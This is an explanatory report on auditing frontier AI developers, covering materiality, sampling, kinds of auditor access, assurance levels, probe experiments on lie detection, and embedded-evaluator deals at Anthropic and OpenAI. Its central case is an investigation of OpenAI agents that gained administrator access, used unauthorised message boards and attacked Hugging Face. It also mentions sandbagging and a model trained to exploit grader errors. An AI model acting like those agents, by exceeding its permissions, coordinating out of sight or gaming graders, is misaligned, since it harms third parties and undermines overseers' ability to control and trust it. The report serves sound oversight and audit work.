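Financial auditors pursue only material errors, meaning errors that could reasonably be expected to change a decision by someone who relies on the accounts. Many start with a number, such as 5% of pre-tax profit, and then use judgement. A $2,000 mistake in a large company's travel expenses isn't material, but a $2,000 bribe may be, because an investor would want to know that the company pays bribes.

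The same error can be material in one AI audit and trivial in another. Suppose a company has promised not to release a model that scores above 50% on a test of hacking skill, and the auditor finds a bug that understates scores by three percentage points. The bug doesn't matter if the model's reported score was 20%, but a reported score of 48% should have been 51%, which is over the limit. METR similarly graded its objections to Anthropic's sabotage report by whether they threatened the main conclusion.

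France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security has advice for evaluators with limited time and money, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They should first establish what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. They should then start with light tests and go deeper if those show signs of a problem. This approach would also save auditors a lot of work, but it may lead them to stop too early, because some abilities appear only when a skilled tester spends days drawing them out.

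Materiality is harder to judge in an AI audit than in a financial one. Accountants can add up errors in dollars, but there is no common unit for a flawed virology test and a gap in agent monitoring. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how large a change in a model's abilities should be before an auditor has to look again. Readers also make different decisions, so a bank choosing a supplier may not care about a weakness that would alarm a national security official. It therefore seems best for the auditor to write down, before testing starts, whose decision the audit is meant to inform and what would change that decision. If the company judges materiality after testing, it will have an incentive to find its own problems immaterial.

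### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

On 29 July 2026, METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The agreement let METR describe the main terms publicly, so outsiders can see how a company and its investigators divided the work on a serious incident.

| Term | Arrangement |
| --- | --- |
| Dates | OpenAI set the window: 26 June to 13 July 2026 |
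| Questions | Seven, about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration |
| Time on OpenAI's premises | Two days planned, six in the end |
| Payment | No fee; OpenAI supplied free use of its models, worth about $400,000 |
| Main exclusions | Safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms |
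| Quotation | At most 30 passages from the agents' raw chains of thought |

The seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question, a reasonable request, although that question was also the most likely to shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

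OpenAI said it chose 26 June as the start date because that was the first time a model had gained administrator access to one of its internal systems, and 13 July as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. The investigators' transcripts supported the end date, but the scope did not let the investigators check the start date. The window left out two things that OpenAI had described in a public talk: agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure had continued after 13 July.

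The investigators got extra days because they kept recording what they could not conclude. Their first draft reported substantial uncertainty about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and OpenAI invited them back. Their second draft warned that they might be missing important events, and OpenAI invited them back again with a much fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI gave them more time and data, but the dates and questions in scope stayed the same. Investigators who have no formal power to widen the scope can still get more evidence if the company wants a firm conclusion and they refuse to write one without that evidence.

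#### Redactions

The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 raw passages of the agents' reasoning. In the public version, they kept 30 and paraphrased others in curly braces. Readers can't compare the paraphrases with the originals, and in some cases the investigators weren't sure what the agent had meant. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, and details of how often the agents' software environments reset. METR judged that the missing details about resets were not material to understanding the incident. In its redaction statement, METR wrote that, except where the report explicitly notes otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information" important to the conclusions.

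#### Critics and METR's answer

*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) credits OpenAI for bringing in outsiders and praises the three researchers. Jackson and Ford mainly object that the company that built the model chose who investigated and what they saw. They also think six days was far too short for more than a thousand long transcripts. The researchers had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, to read the transcripts. They could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents.

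Others objected to the voluntary arrangement itself. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who wanted a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and would work with outside experts such as METR. In September, US senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the information available to the investigators.

METR had explained its choices in its report, published the day before Jackson and Ford's article. It wrote that it knew it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR still stood by its conclusions and called the exercise an excellent precedent. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, agreed with the critics on the larger point. According to Jackson and Ford, she wrote that the world shouldn't have to rely on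 companies to bring in investigators voluntarily.

The objection to the dates is stronger than the objection about access to the main model. OpenAI said that it had locked the model away from its own researchers too, so the investigators were not at a special disadvantage, although the decision to lock it away was OpenAI's. But even the objection to the dates may miss the more important limit, which was the scope of the agreed questions. Jackson and Ford list several occasions when OpenAI staff might have spotted the activity early. Two of them, a finding by an internal team on 27 June and an outage on 5 July, fell inside the window. The investigators still could not judge OpenAI's response, and a longer window would not have helped, because the agreed questions excluded its safeguards.

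#### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a more ambitious plan that METR published the day before it reached the agreement. Under the plan, developers would log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely.

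One part of such an investigation would establish what happened, including which safeguards were active and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The other would examine whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly and whether the developer's planned repairs would reliably address its causes. To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier incidents. Ideally they would also run ablation tests, removing part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

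METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face work fits the narrower description. Six of its seven questions closely matched items in the plan, but the agreement left out three large topics: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how much further the agents might have gone, and, most important for preventing another incident, how training had produced the behaviour.

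### What an audit costs the company

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a limited audit of one system might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a broader one lasting several months $1 million or more. Continuous auditing with specialised technical checks could cost several million dollars a year. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 of computing alone, which would have consumed much or all of the budget for a limited audit.

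Financial auditing offers better data on costs. US law requires larger listed companies to have an outside auditor attest to their internal controls over financial reporting, but exempts many smaller ones. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that audit fees rose by a median of roughly $220,000, or 13%, in the year companies outgrew the exemption. Some of this increase may reflect the companies' growing size and complexity rather than the new requirement. The figure also excludes the time their own staff spent on the work. The office found that compliance cost larger companies more in total but smaller ones more relative to their size, which is likely to be true for AI developers too.

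For the largest developers, staff time is probably a greater burden than money, because the people who can explain a training run are usually busy with the next one. The Hugging Face investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers during the company's own response to the incident. OpenAI also had to assemble several sets of data and comment on four rounds of drafts.

An audit can also delay a model's release. If the company has to wait for the auditor to finish, each extra week costs it sales and gives competitors time to catch up. This puts pressure on the auditor to finish quickly, which can lower the quality of the audit.

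Every outsider who sees model weights, training methods or the details of a safeguard could leak them or have a laptop stolen. Companies can reduce this risk by having auditors work on the premises and on company machines, as the Hugging Face investigators did, but this takes more staff time. It also makes checking harder. After leaving OpenAI's premises, the investigators couldn't go back to the data to confirm a few anecdotes they had added to the report.

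The remaining burden is duplicated work. OpenAI worked with METR and Redwood, and also engaged CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to validate key findings about the same incident. Blumenthal then gave OpenAI about two weeks to list, among other things, every incident in which its agents had escaped containment. The investigators' scope had excluded any wider pattern of incidents. He might have asked even if the scope had included one, but leaving out what people most want to know may save a company less work than it expects.

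### Reducing the burden

The least burdensome starting point is what the company has already written. If it has published a claim with evidence, the auditor can test that argument without reconstructing the company's safety work from scratch. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports began this way. But because the company decides which claims to make, the auditor may never examine a risk that the company failed to mention. The auditor can compensate by adding a few claims to test, such as "no internal model has wider permissions than the ones described here".

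Auditors can also put most of their effort where the possible harm is greatest. Brundage and colleagues recommend limited audits for frontier developers in general and deeper ones for the most advanced. The advanced group might, for example, consist of companies that, in the past year, had a system no more than three months behind the best. The European Union's code of practice similarly limits the work by exempting some models from external evaluation. Tiers work only if someone can tell roughly how dangerous a model is before examining it closely, because a dangerous model placed in a low tier gets a light check, which is the least likely to reveal the mistake.

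A returning auditor might review only what has changed. This avoids much repetition, but small changes can add up. If the auditor skips any version that scores less than two points above the previous one on a test of dangerous capabilities, the model could gain almost 20 points over ten releases without being reviewed. The auditor can avoid this by comparing each version with the last one it fully examined. This comparison can still miss changes that are harmless separately but dangerous together, so an occasional full review is worthwhile.

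Audits held only on fixed dates waste effort when nothing has happened and respond too late to incidents. Brundage and colleagues would match the timing to how fast each thing changes. Auditors would look at governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents as they occur, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change daily. But an event can trigger an audit only if someone notices it. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. Jackson and Ford report that an OpenAI team had seen message-board activity as early as late May. An audit triggered by the company's recognition of the incident would therefore have started late. Adding an annual audit would limit such delays, since it takes place whether or not anyone has noticed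 a problem.

The most direct way to reduce duplicated requests is to reuse evidence. If one auditor has tested a model's ability to help with biological weapons, an insurer and a government institute may not need to commission the same test. Because evidence goes out of date, Brundage and colleagues would tie each certification to a model version, its safety settings and the way the company deploys it, and downgrade the certification when any of these changes materially. Everyone who relies on the first auditor's work also relies on its errors, so later auditors could repeat a small, randomly chosen part of that work to check it.

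### Sampling

Auditors use sampling when there are too many records to read. Imagine that a company says its staff properly reviewed nearly all the alerts from its system for monitoring agents. The auditor draws some alerts at random and checks each one by hand. If a share $p$ of all the reviews is defective, each random draw has a probability of $1-p$ of being clean, and the probability that $n$ draws are all clean is

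$$(1-p)^n.$$

The auditor wants enough draws that a perfectly clean sample would be surprising if the defect rate were 5% or more. By the usual convention, "surprising" means a probability below 5%. So $n$ has to satisfy

$$0.95^n < 0.05, \quad \text{or} \quad n > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4.$$

An auditor needs at least 59 records, all without defects, to conclude with 95% confidence that the defect rate is below 5%, because $0.95^{59} \approx 0.0485$. To conclude that the rate is below 1%, the auditor needs 299, because $0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495$.

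| Claim the auditor wants to support | Clean random records needed |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than 10% are defective | 29 |
| Fewer than 5% are defective | 59 |
| Fewer than 1% are defective | 299 |
| Fewer than 0.1% are defective | 2,995 |

These numbers hardly depend on how many records the company has, provided that it has far more than the auditor draws. A sample of 59 is enough for ten thousand alerts or ten million, which is why sampling saves so much work. But none of the 59 can have a defect. An auditor who wants to allow for one defect and still support a defect rate below 5% must plan for 93 records from the start.

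Random sampling finds common problems but is likely to miss rare ones. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board. If there were 30,000 agents in total, that would be 4% of them, and a random sample of 59 transcripts would have had about a 91% chance of including at least one from an agent that used the board. If only one agent had gone wrong, the same sample would have had about a 0.2% chance of including its transcript. Even a defect rate below 1% allows for nearly 10,000 defects among a million records. When one bad event could be catastrophic, auditors also need to search directly for signs of trouble.

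#### When the company picks the records

This arithmetic assumes that the auditor drew the records at random. If 2,000 of a company's 10,000 records are defective, the probability that 59 random records are all clean is about two in a million. If the company picks the 59 from the 8,000 good ones, the probability is 100%. The same would be true if 9,000 records were defective, as long as the company could find 59 clean ones. A clean sample chosen by the company therefore gives the auditor no information about the defect rate, however many records it contains.

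A company can give investigators an incomplete set of records without being dishonest. For the first two visits in the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether the set was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, but the investigators could match only three of these to agents in their transcripts. OpenAI searched more carefully and matched six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity.

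For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every transcript from the incident period that mentioned the board's address, nearly 1,200 in total. METR drew another 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and believed it had identified who wrote six more. If it was right about those six, only one message in 100 could not be matched to the transcripts, which supports an estimate, at 95% confidence, that less than 5% of messages were missing from them. The fuller records also changed the team's understanding of the incident. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, wrote that their understanding of events and of the agents' aims "shifted greatly during our last time on premises", as Jackson and Ford report.

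The investigators could run this check because they also had the message board, a second set of records that did not depend on how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts. Other auditors could use a developer's records of computing use in the same way, by picking runs at random and asking for the transcript of each. They would still have to trust that those records were complete.

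## What auditors may see, and how much certainty that buys

The Hugging Face investigators could tell that their transcripts were incomplete only because they also had the agents' message board. An auditor may be free to ask a question and still lack the evidence to answer it, so readers need to know what the auditor saw as well as what it set out to examine.

### Kinds of access

An auditor needs no permission to use a public product. Like any customer, it can open an account, ask the chatbot for help with a cyberattack and record the replies. This is a good way to learn what ordinary users encounter. But when the chatbot refuses, the auditor can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or a filter blocked the answer.

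An **application programming interface (API)** lets the auditor's own software send a model thousands of queries. The company chooses which version of the model answers them. In 2025, OpenAI said it had given outside testers early versions of its models, and had let those working on cybersecurity and biology try models with and without safeguards. If the model without safeguards can plan an attack and the model with them refuses, the tester knows that safety depends on the safeguards. OpenAI also let biology experts try their own scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer any request, however harmful.

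Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, but customers often see only a summary. An auditor who can read the full chain of thought can look for signs of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model failed deliberately, but the reasoning sometimes does. OpenAI gave several organisations this access for that purpose. The method can miss sandbagging because a model may leave the evidence out of what it writes.

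A **model's internals** are its weights and its activations, which are the numbers each layer passes to the next as the model processes an input. An auditor can retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities if it has the weights, and can look for patterns that accompany lying if it has the activations. Researchers call access to only inputs and outputs "black-box", access to everything inside "white-box", and access somewhere in between "grey-box".

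**Training records** include the data, the versions of the model saved during training, and the behaviour that the company rewarded. An auditor needs them to find out why a model behaves as it does. For example, METR questioned whether training had put pressure on the chain of thought of Anthropic's models, and tests of the finished models could not have settled this.

**Internal logs** record what the models actually did at work. They include agents' transcripts, alerts from monitoring systems and records of computing use.

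Finally, an auditor can read company documents and conduct **staff interviews**. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and spoken answers from key employees. Employees can tell an auditor about a worrying prototype that the auditor would not discover by testing a different model. But they can also be mistaken, or reluctant to criticise their employer.

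These kinds of access provide different information, so ranking them from shallow to deep is misleading. A team with a model's weights and no logs can learn a great deal about what the model could do but nothing about what the company lets it do. A team with logs and interviews but no way to query the model has the opposite problem. The Hugging Face investigators partly had this second problem because they could not run the main model involved.

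### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants recognise two main degrees of assurance, and each has its own form of words.

An auditor who gives **reasonable assurance**, as in the yearly audit of a company's accounts, gathers enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely. The auditor then states the conclusion positively, for example "in our opinion, the accounts give a fair picture." Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, because auditors work from samples and managers can forge documents.

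An auditor who gives **limited assurance**, as in many reviews of quarterly figures, does much less work than one who gives reasonable assurance. The auditor mostly questions managers and checks that the figures are consistent with one another, then reports only that nothing has come to their attention that suggests the figures are materially wrong.

Suppose an AI company claims that its staff review every serious alert from its agent-monitoring system within a day. For limited assurance, an auditor might interview the head of monitoring, read the written procedure and look at the monthly totals. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also pick alerts at random, trace each one to the person who handled it, and perhaps plant some misbehaviour to see whether the system raised an alert. These extra checks would probably reveal an employee who had been closing alerts unread, which a limited-assurance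 audit could easily miss.

"We found no evidence that the model deceives its users" is an honest way to report a negative result, but readers can easily mistake it for a finding that the model does not deceive. A team could truthfully write it after searching for months with access to the weights or after sending a few hundred queries in a week, so it means very little without a list of what the auditors did.

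Accountants don't attach a percentage to either reasonable or limited assurance. An auditor who checks 59 randomly chosen records and finds no defects can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the records in the full set are defective, but that figure doesn't cover the chance that someone altered the records beforehand.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits largely by how much the auditor must trust the company. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine all the relevant systems, processes and risks.

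| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company provides | Mainly whether claims about a particular system hold up | Best current practice; the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Less, because the auditor sees more non-public evidence | Also how well the company as a whole manages its risks | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
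| AAL-3 | Little | The same, with more confidence and across all relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Not even the company's honesty | Also that the company has not deceived the auditor about anything material | Not yet feasible |

A company might claim that it monitors all of its internal agents. At AAL-1, it might give the auditor a copy of the monitoring system and a description of where it runs. The auditor could then report that the system catches misbehaving agents, assuming the description is right. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview the engineers and compare the number of agents in the monitoring logs with the number in the computing records.

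At AAL-3, the auditor would want to trace every route by which an agent could start, including any the engineers forgot to mention. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to rule out that the company runs unmonitored agents on hidden computers or edited the logs before handing them over.

Brundage and colleagues consider the upper two levels infeasible for technical and organisational reasons. An auditor who reads a log on a company's computer sees only what the company's software displays, which could be forged. To rule out forgery, the auditor would need records that the company could not alter, probably produced by special hardware on every relevant machine. The auditor would also need a way to confirm that the model it examined is the one customers use. The organisational problem is finding enough qualified people to follow a large company's work and persuading the company to let them. Brundage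 and colleagues call for research on both levels and for early pilots of AAL-3, and later AAL-4, at the leading companies.

AAL-4 requires more certainty than financial auditors promise. They offer reasonable assurance, which means a competent auditor can still miss a clever fraud, and investors accept that risk. AI may warrant a stricter standard in some cases, such as an agreement between rival countries that suspect each other of cheating, but AAL-4 seems excessive for an ordinary commercial audit.

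However, a lower-level audit such as AAL-1 provides good evidence if the company is honest but weak evidence if it isn't, and outsiders commission audits partly because they don't know whether the company is honest.

### Experiments on access

Researchers can test whether deeper access improves an audit by hiding a flaw in a model and seeing which auditors find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the automated graders that score answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The teams with the model's weights and training data found the objective, and the team with only API access did not. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) also cites this result.

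The result suggests that API access can be too little, but it doesn't show which part of the extra access mattered. A team that found the objective by reading the training data might not have needed the weights. Only one team failed, so luck and skill may also have played a part.

Goyal and colleagues were more systematic, separately varying how far into the model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how much computing its method used. Their "auditor" was a probe, a small neural network that receives whatever information the terms of the audit allow and predicts the answer. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could score every prediction. They ran each combination of resources 64 times with different random choices.

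| Audit task | Models audited | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate |
| Detect a response that the developer has swapped | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model |
| Detect lies | Four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 per model |

#### Measuring fairness

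A classifier sorts cases into classes, such as loan applications to approve or reject. Its fairness gap is the difference between its average predictions for two groups. If $f(x)$ is the prediction for applicant $x$, and $a$ marks the applicant's group, then

$$\Delta = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=0]\,\big|.$$

A model that approves 40% of one group and 30% of the other has a gap of 0.10.

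For this task, deeper access to the model's internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries.

The reason is mostly statistical. Suppose an auditor simply compares approval rates, using $n$ queries split equally between the groups. In the worst case, the standard error of the estimated gap is

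$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n/2}+\frac{0.25}{n/2}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which is 0.5 for four queries and 0.1 for 100. The model's outputs already contain the information the auditor needs, and the difficulty is getting enough of them. New York City's bias audits ask a question of this kind, so their auditors would probably gain more from a larger set of hiring decisions than from the weights of the hiring tool.

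#### Catching a swapped response

In the second task, the developer cheats. When the auditor asks about one applicant, the developer returns the model's response for a similar applicant who got the opposite result. The probe has to classify each response as genuine or swapped.

Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine response. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

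Probes given only the model's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or how many queries they made. Averaged over the different amounts of data and computing, the score rose by 0.08 when the probe was also given the raw number behind the prediction. It rose by another 0.06 with the hidden layer closest to the output, hardly at all with the middle layer, and by 0.05 with the layer closest to the input. The layer closest to the input probably helps because it retains traces of which applicant the model was actually processing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

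Those gains add up to an average score of roughly 0.7, so even full access left many fakes undetected. A determined cheat might also forge the internal numbers, though Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing a single answer. The task is a small version of the problem that separates AAL-4 from the other levels, which is judging whether the company's evidence is real. It suggests that an auditor worried about dishonesty should ask to see inside the model, but shouldn't expect certainty even then.

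#### Detecting lies

The third task used an existing collection of honest and dishonest replies. In the main experiment, the model had been instructed to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A false reply counted as a lie only if the model otherwise answered correctly about the same statement. The probe received the user's question and the reply, but not the instruction.

Access mattered most here, although a little was nearly enough. The hidden layer closest to the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. The researchers could also compare access with data directly:

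| What the probe had | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many transcripts almost made up for the missing layer. Goyal and colleagues call such resources fungible, meaning that an auditor can sometimes substitute one for another. This could help in negotiations, where a company that refuses to share its weights might agree to supply more transcripts or a single layer's activations. However, how well one resource replaces another varies by model. With only the text of the reply, probes scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so full access helped much more with Mistral.

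With full access and all the data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. In one new setting, where a user pressured the model into changing its answer by making the honest choice seem harmful, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored just below 0.5. Extra data or access sometimes lowered the scores on new kinds of lies, plausibly because the probes learned details specific to the lies they had trained on. The lower average is more relevant to auditors of frontier models, who are usually looking for a kind of deception that nobody has labelled yet.

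Even a good lie detector leaves an auditor with a lot of work if lies are rare. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is a lie, and a detector catches 90% of lies but wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. Out of 100,000 replies, it flags 90 of the 100 lies and 4,995 honest replies. The auditor has to read all 5,085 flagged replies, of which fewer than 2% are lies.

These results give only a rough guide to real audits. The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five inputs each, so they were tiny compared with a commercial language model, and they learned from synthetic data. The third task covered just four models, all with published weights. Its probes also learned from examples with known answers, whereas a real auditor rarely has many proven lies from the model it is auditing. A better method might achieve more with the same access.

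The experiments also cover only access to a model. Nobody has measured how much an auditor gains from access to the company, such as a week of interviews or a year of logs. The companies' promises in September 2026 were mainly about this kind of access.

### The September promises

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first promise in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called on each frontier company to give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators" (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026), and said Anthropic would do so whether or not others followed. The evaluators would check that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trained them.

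Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Elon Musk backed the idea too, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

An employee can see more of a developer's work than an ordinary outside tester, who receives a model, a deadline and perhaps a contact who answers emails. The employee can read old discussions, ask a colleague why a test disappeared from a report, and notice a problem that nobody thought to include in the auditor's instructions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) describes evaluators who can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to staff. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see.

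A few days later, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, proposed a starting point. It argued that evaluators inside a company could better assess risks that depend on how the company uses its own models. It recommended continuous assessment of at least three areas: how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned.

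Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for its outside assessors, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A company can reasonably set priorities for its assessors, but an employee-like evaluator would be useful partly for finding things the company didn't list.

### What Anthropic granted

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. It also lists SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and mentions early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

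IT之家 reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff members company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team. Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on risk.

The comparison with Anthropic's risk team gives outsiders something to check, because METR can say whether risk staff can open a file that METR can't. "Employee-like" alone would be vague, since employees differ widely in what they can see. Accenture's role is broader and less clearly defined. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, is to lead the work, which includes red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards.

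METR soon used its position to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to read it. METR had come close to knowing what Anthropic knew, as Anthropic intended, but that knowledge was incomplete on this question. Better access can let an auditor know as much as the company does, but it can't supply an answer that the company doesn't have.

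Gyges thinks the arrangement is much too weak. Besides doubting METR's independence, he argues that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. He is right about the authority. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei gave as a precedent, work inside banks under powers that the banks can't cancel, while METR works inside Anthropic by invitation. This difference matters most when the evaluators are about to find something serious. But it doesn't make the access useless in the meantime, and a company that expelled its evaluators after publicly promising them access would attract the suspicion it hoped to avoid.

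### What OpenAI granted

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research and METR were among those that had worked with the company before. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company specialising in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The announcement and the assessors' own statements describe four quite different jobs.

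| Assessor | Question | Access and time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would the safeguards detect it? | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run produce misbehaviour that its own tests missed? | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
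| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour? | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | What do the model's internals reveal about problems in training? | Interpretability researchers working inside OpenAI |

Some of this access is deep. METR can take samples from different stages of OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its behaviour. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and change its searches as it learns more. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally.

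Goodfire's work hardly fits the definition of an audit, and most of it resembles skilled consulting. The main readers of its findings are OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make improvements. Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns.

The agreements still fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to "scoped rules of access", and its title presents the pilot as only a step towards embedded evaluations.

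NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes two restrictions on the assessors. OpenAI approves in advance which employees may talk to them, and if any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. The assessors also lack access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees.

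OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, and the company had fired him in the autumn. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retreat from quietly.

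Mowshowitz's more generous view seems right. He welcomes the agreements because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to sign, but he insists that the agreements don't fulfil the pledge. OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which is plausible, since the accord calls only for an external auditor or evaluator. The accord set a lower standard than Altman had set for himself less than three weeks earlier.

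| Feature | September promises | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level of access | Like an employee's | Roughly that of the company's risk team | Selected models, records and systems for each assessment |
| Staff | An employee can ask anyone | Company encourages staff to share | Pre-approved staff, with requests for others |
| Duration | Ongoing | No end date announced | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |

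The restriction on conversations probably limits an assessment more than the short timetable does. An assessor with a defined question can answer it well from selected records, and six weeks may be enough to review a set of tests. But an evaluator would find out from staff conversations and Slack if the question was wrong or a more serious problem lay elsewhere. An evaluator who could read the company's internal messages might have asked about the agents' unauthorised message boards in late May, when an OpenAI team saw activity there, while one who could see only a list of approved tests would have had no reason to ask.

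Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. This makes each refusal visible, which was impossible under the silent exits in METR's spring pilot. Transluce can also take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce and OpenAI intend to conduct a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027.

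### Protecting the company's secrets

Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict auditors' access. An attacker could use the details of a safeguard to get around it, and a competitor could save months of work by learning how a rival trained its models. If someone copied the weights, the company could never recover the copy.

OpenAI is giving Transluce devices and a workspace on its premises, much as Anthropic has done for METR. When auditors work on site, a company has less reason to withhold sensitive material, which is why GovAI's researchers see deeper access and stronger security as compatible. But the auditors then depend on company machines, so the company could, in principle, see which files they open and work out what they suspect before they are ready to raise it.

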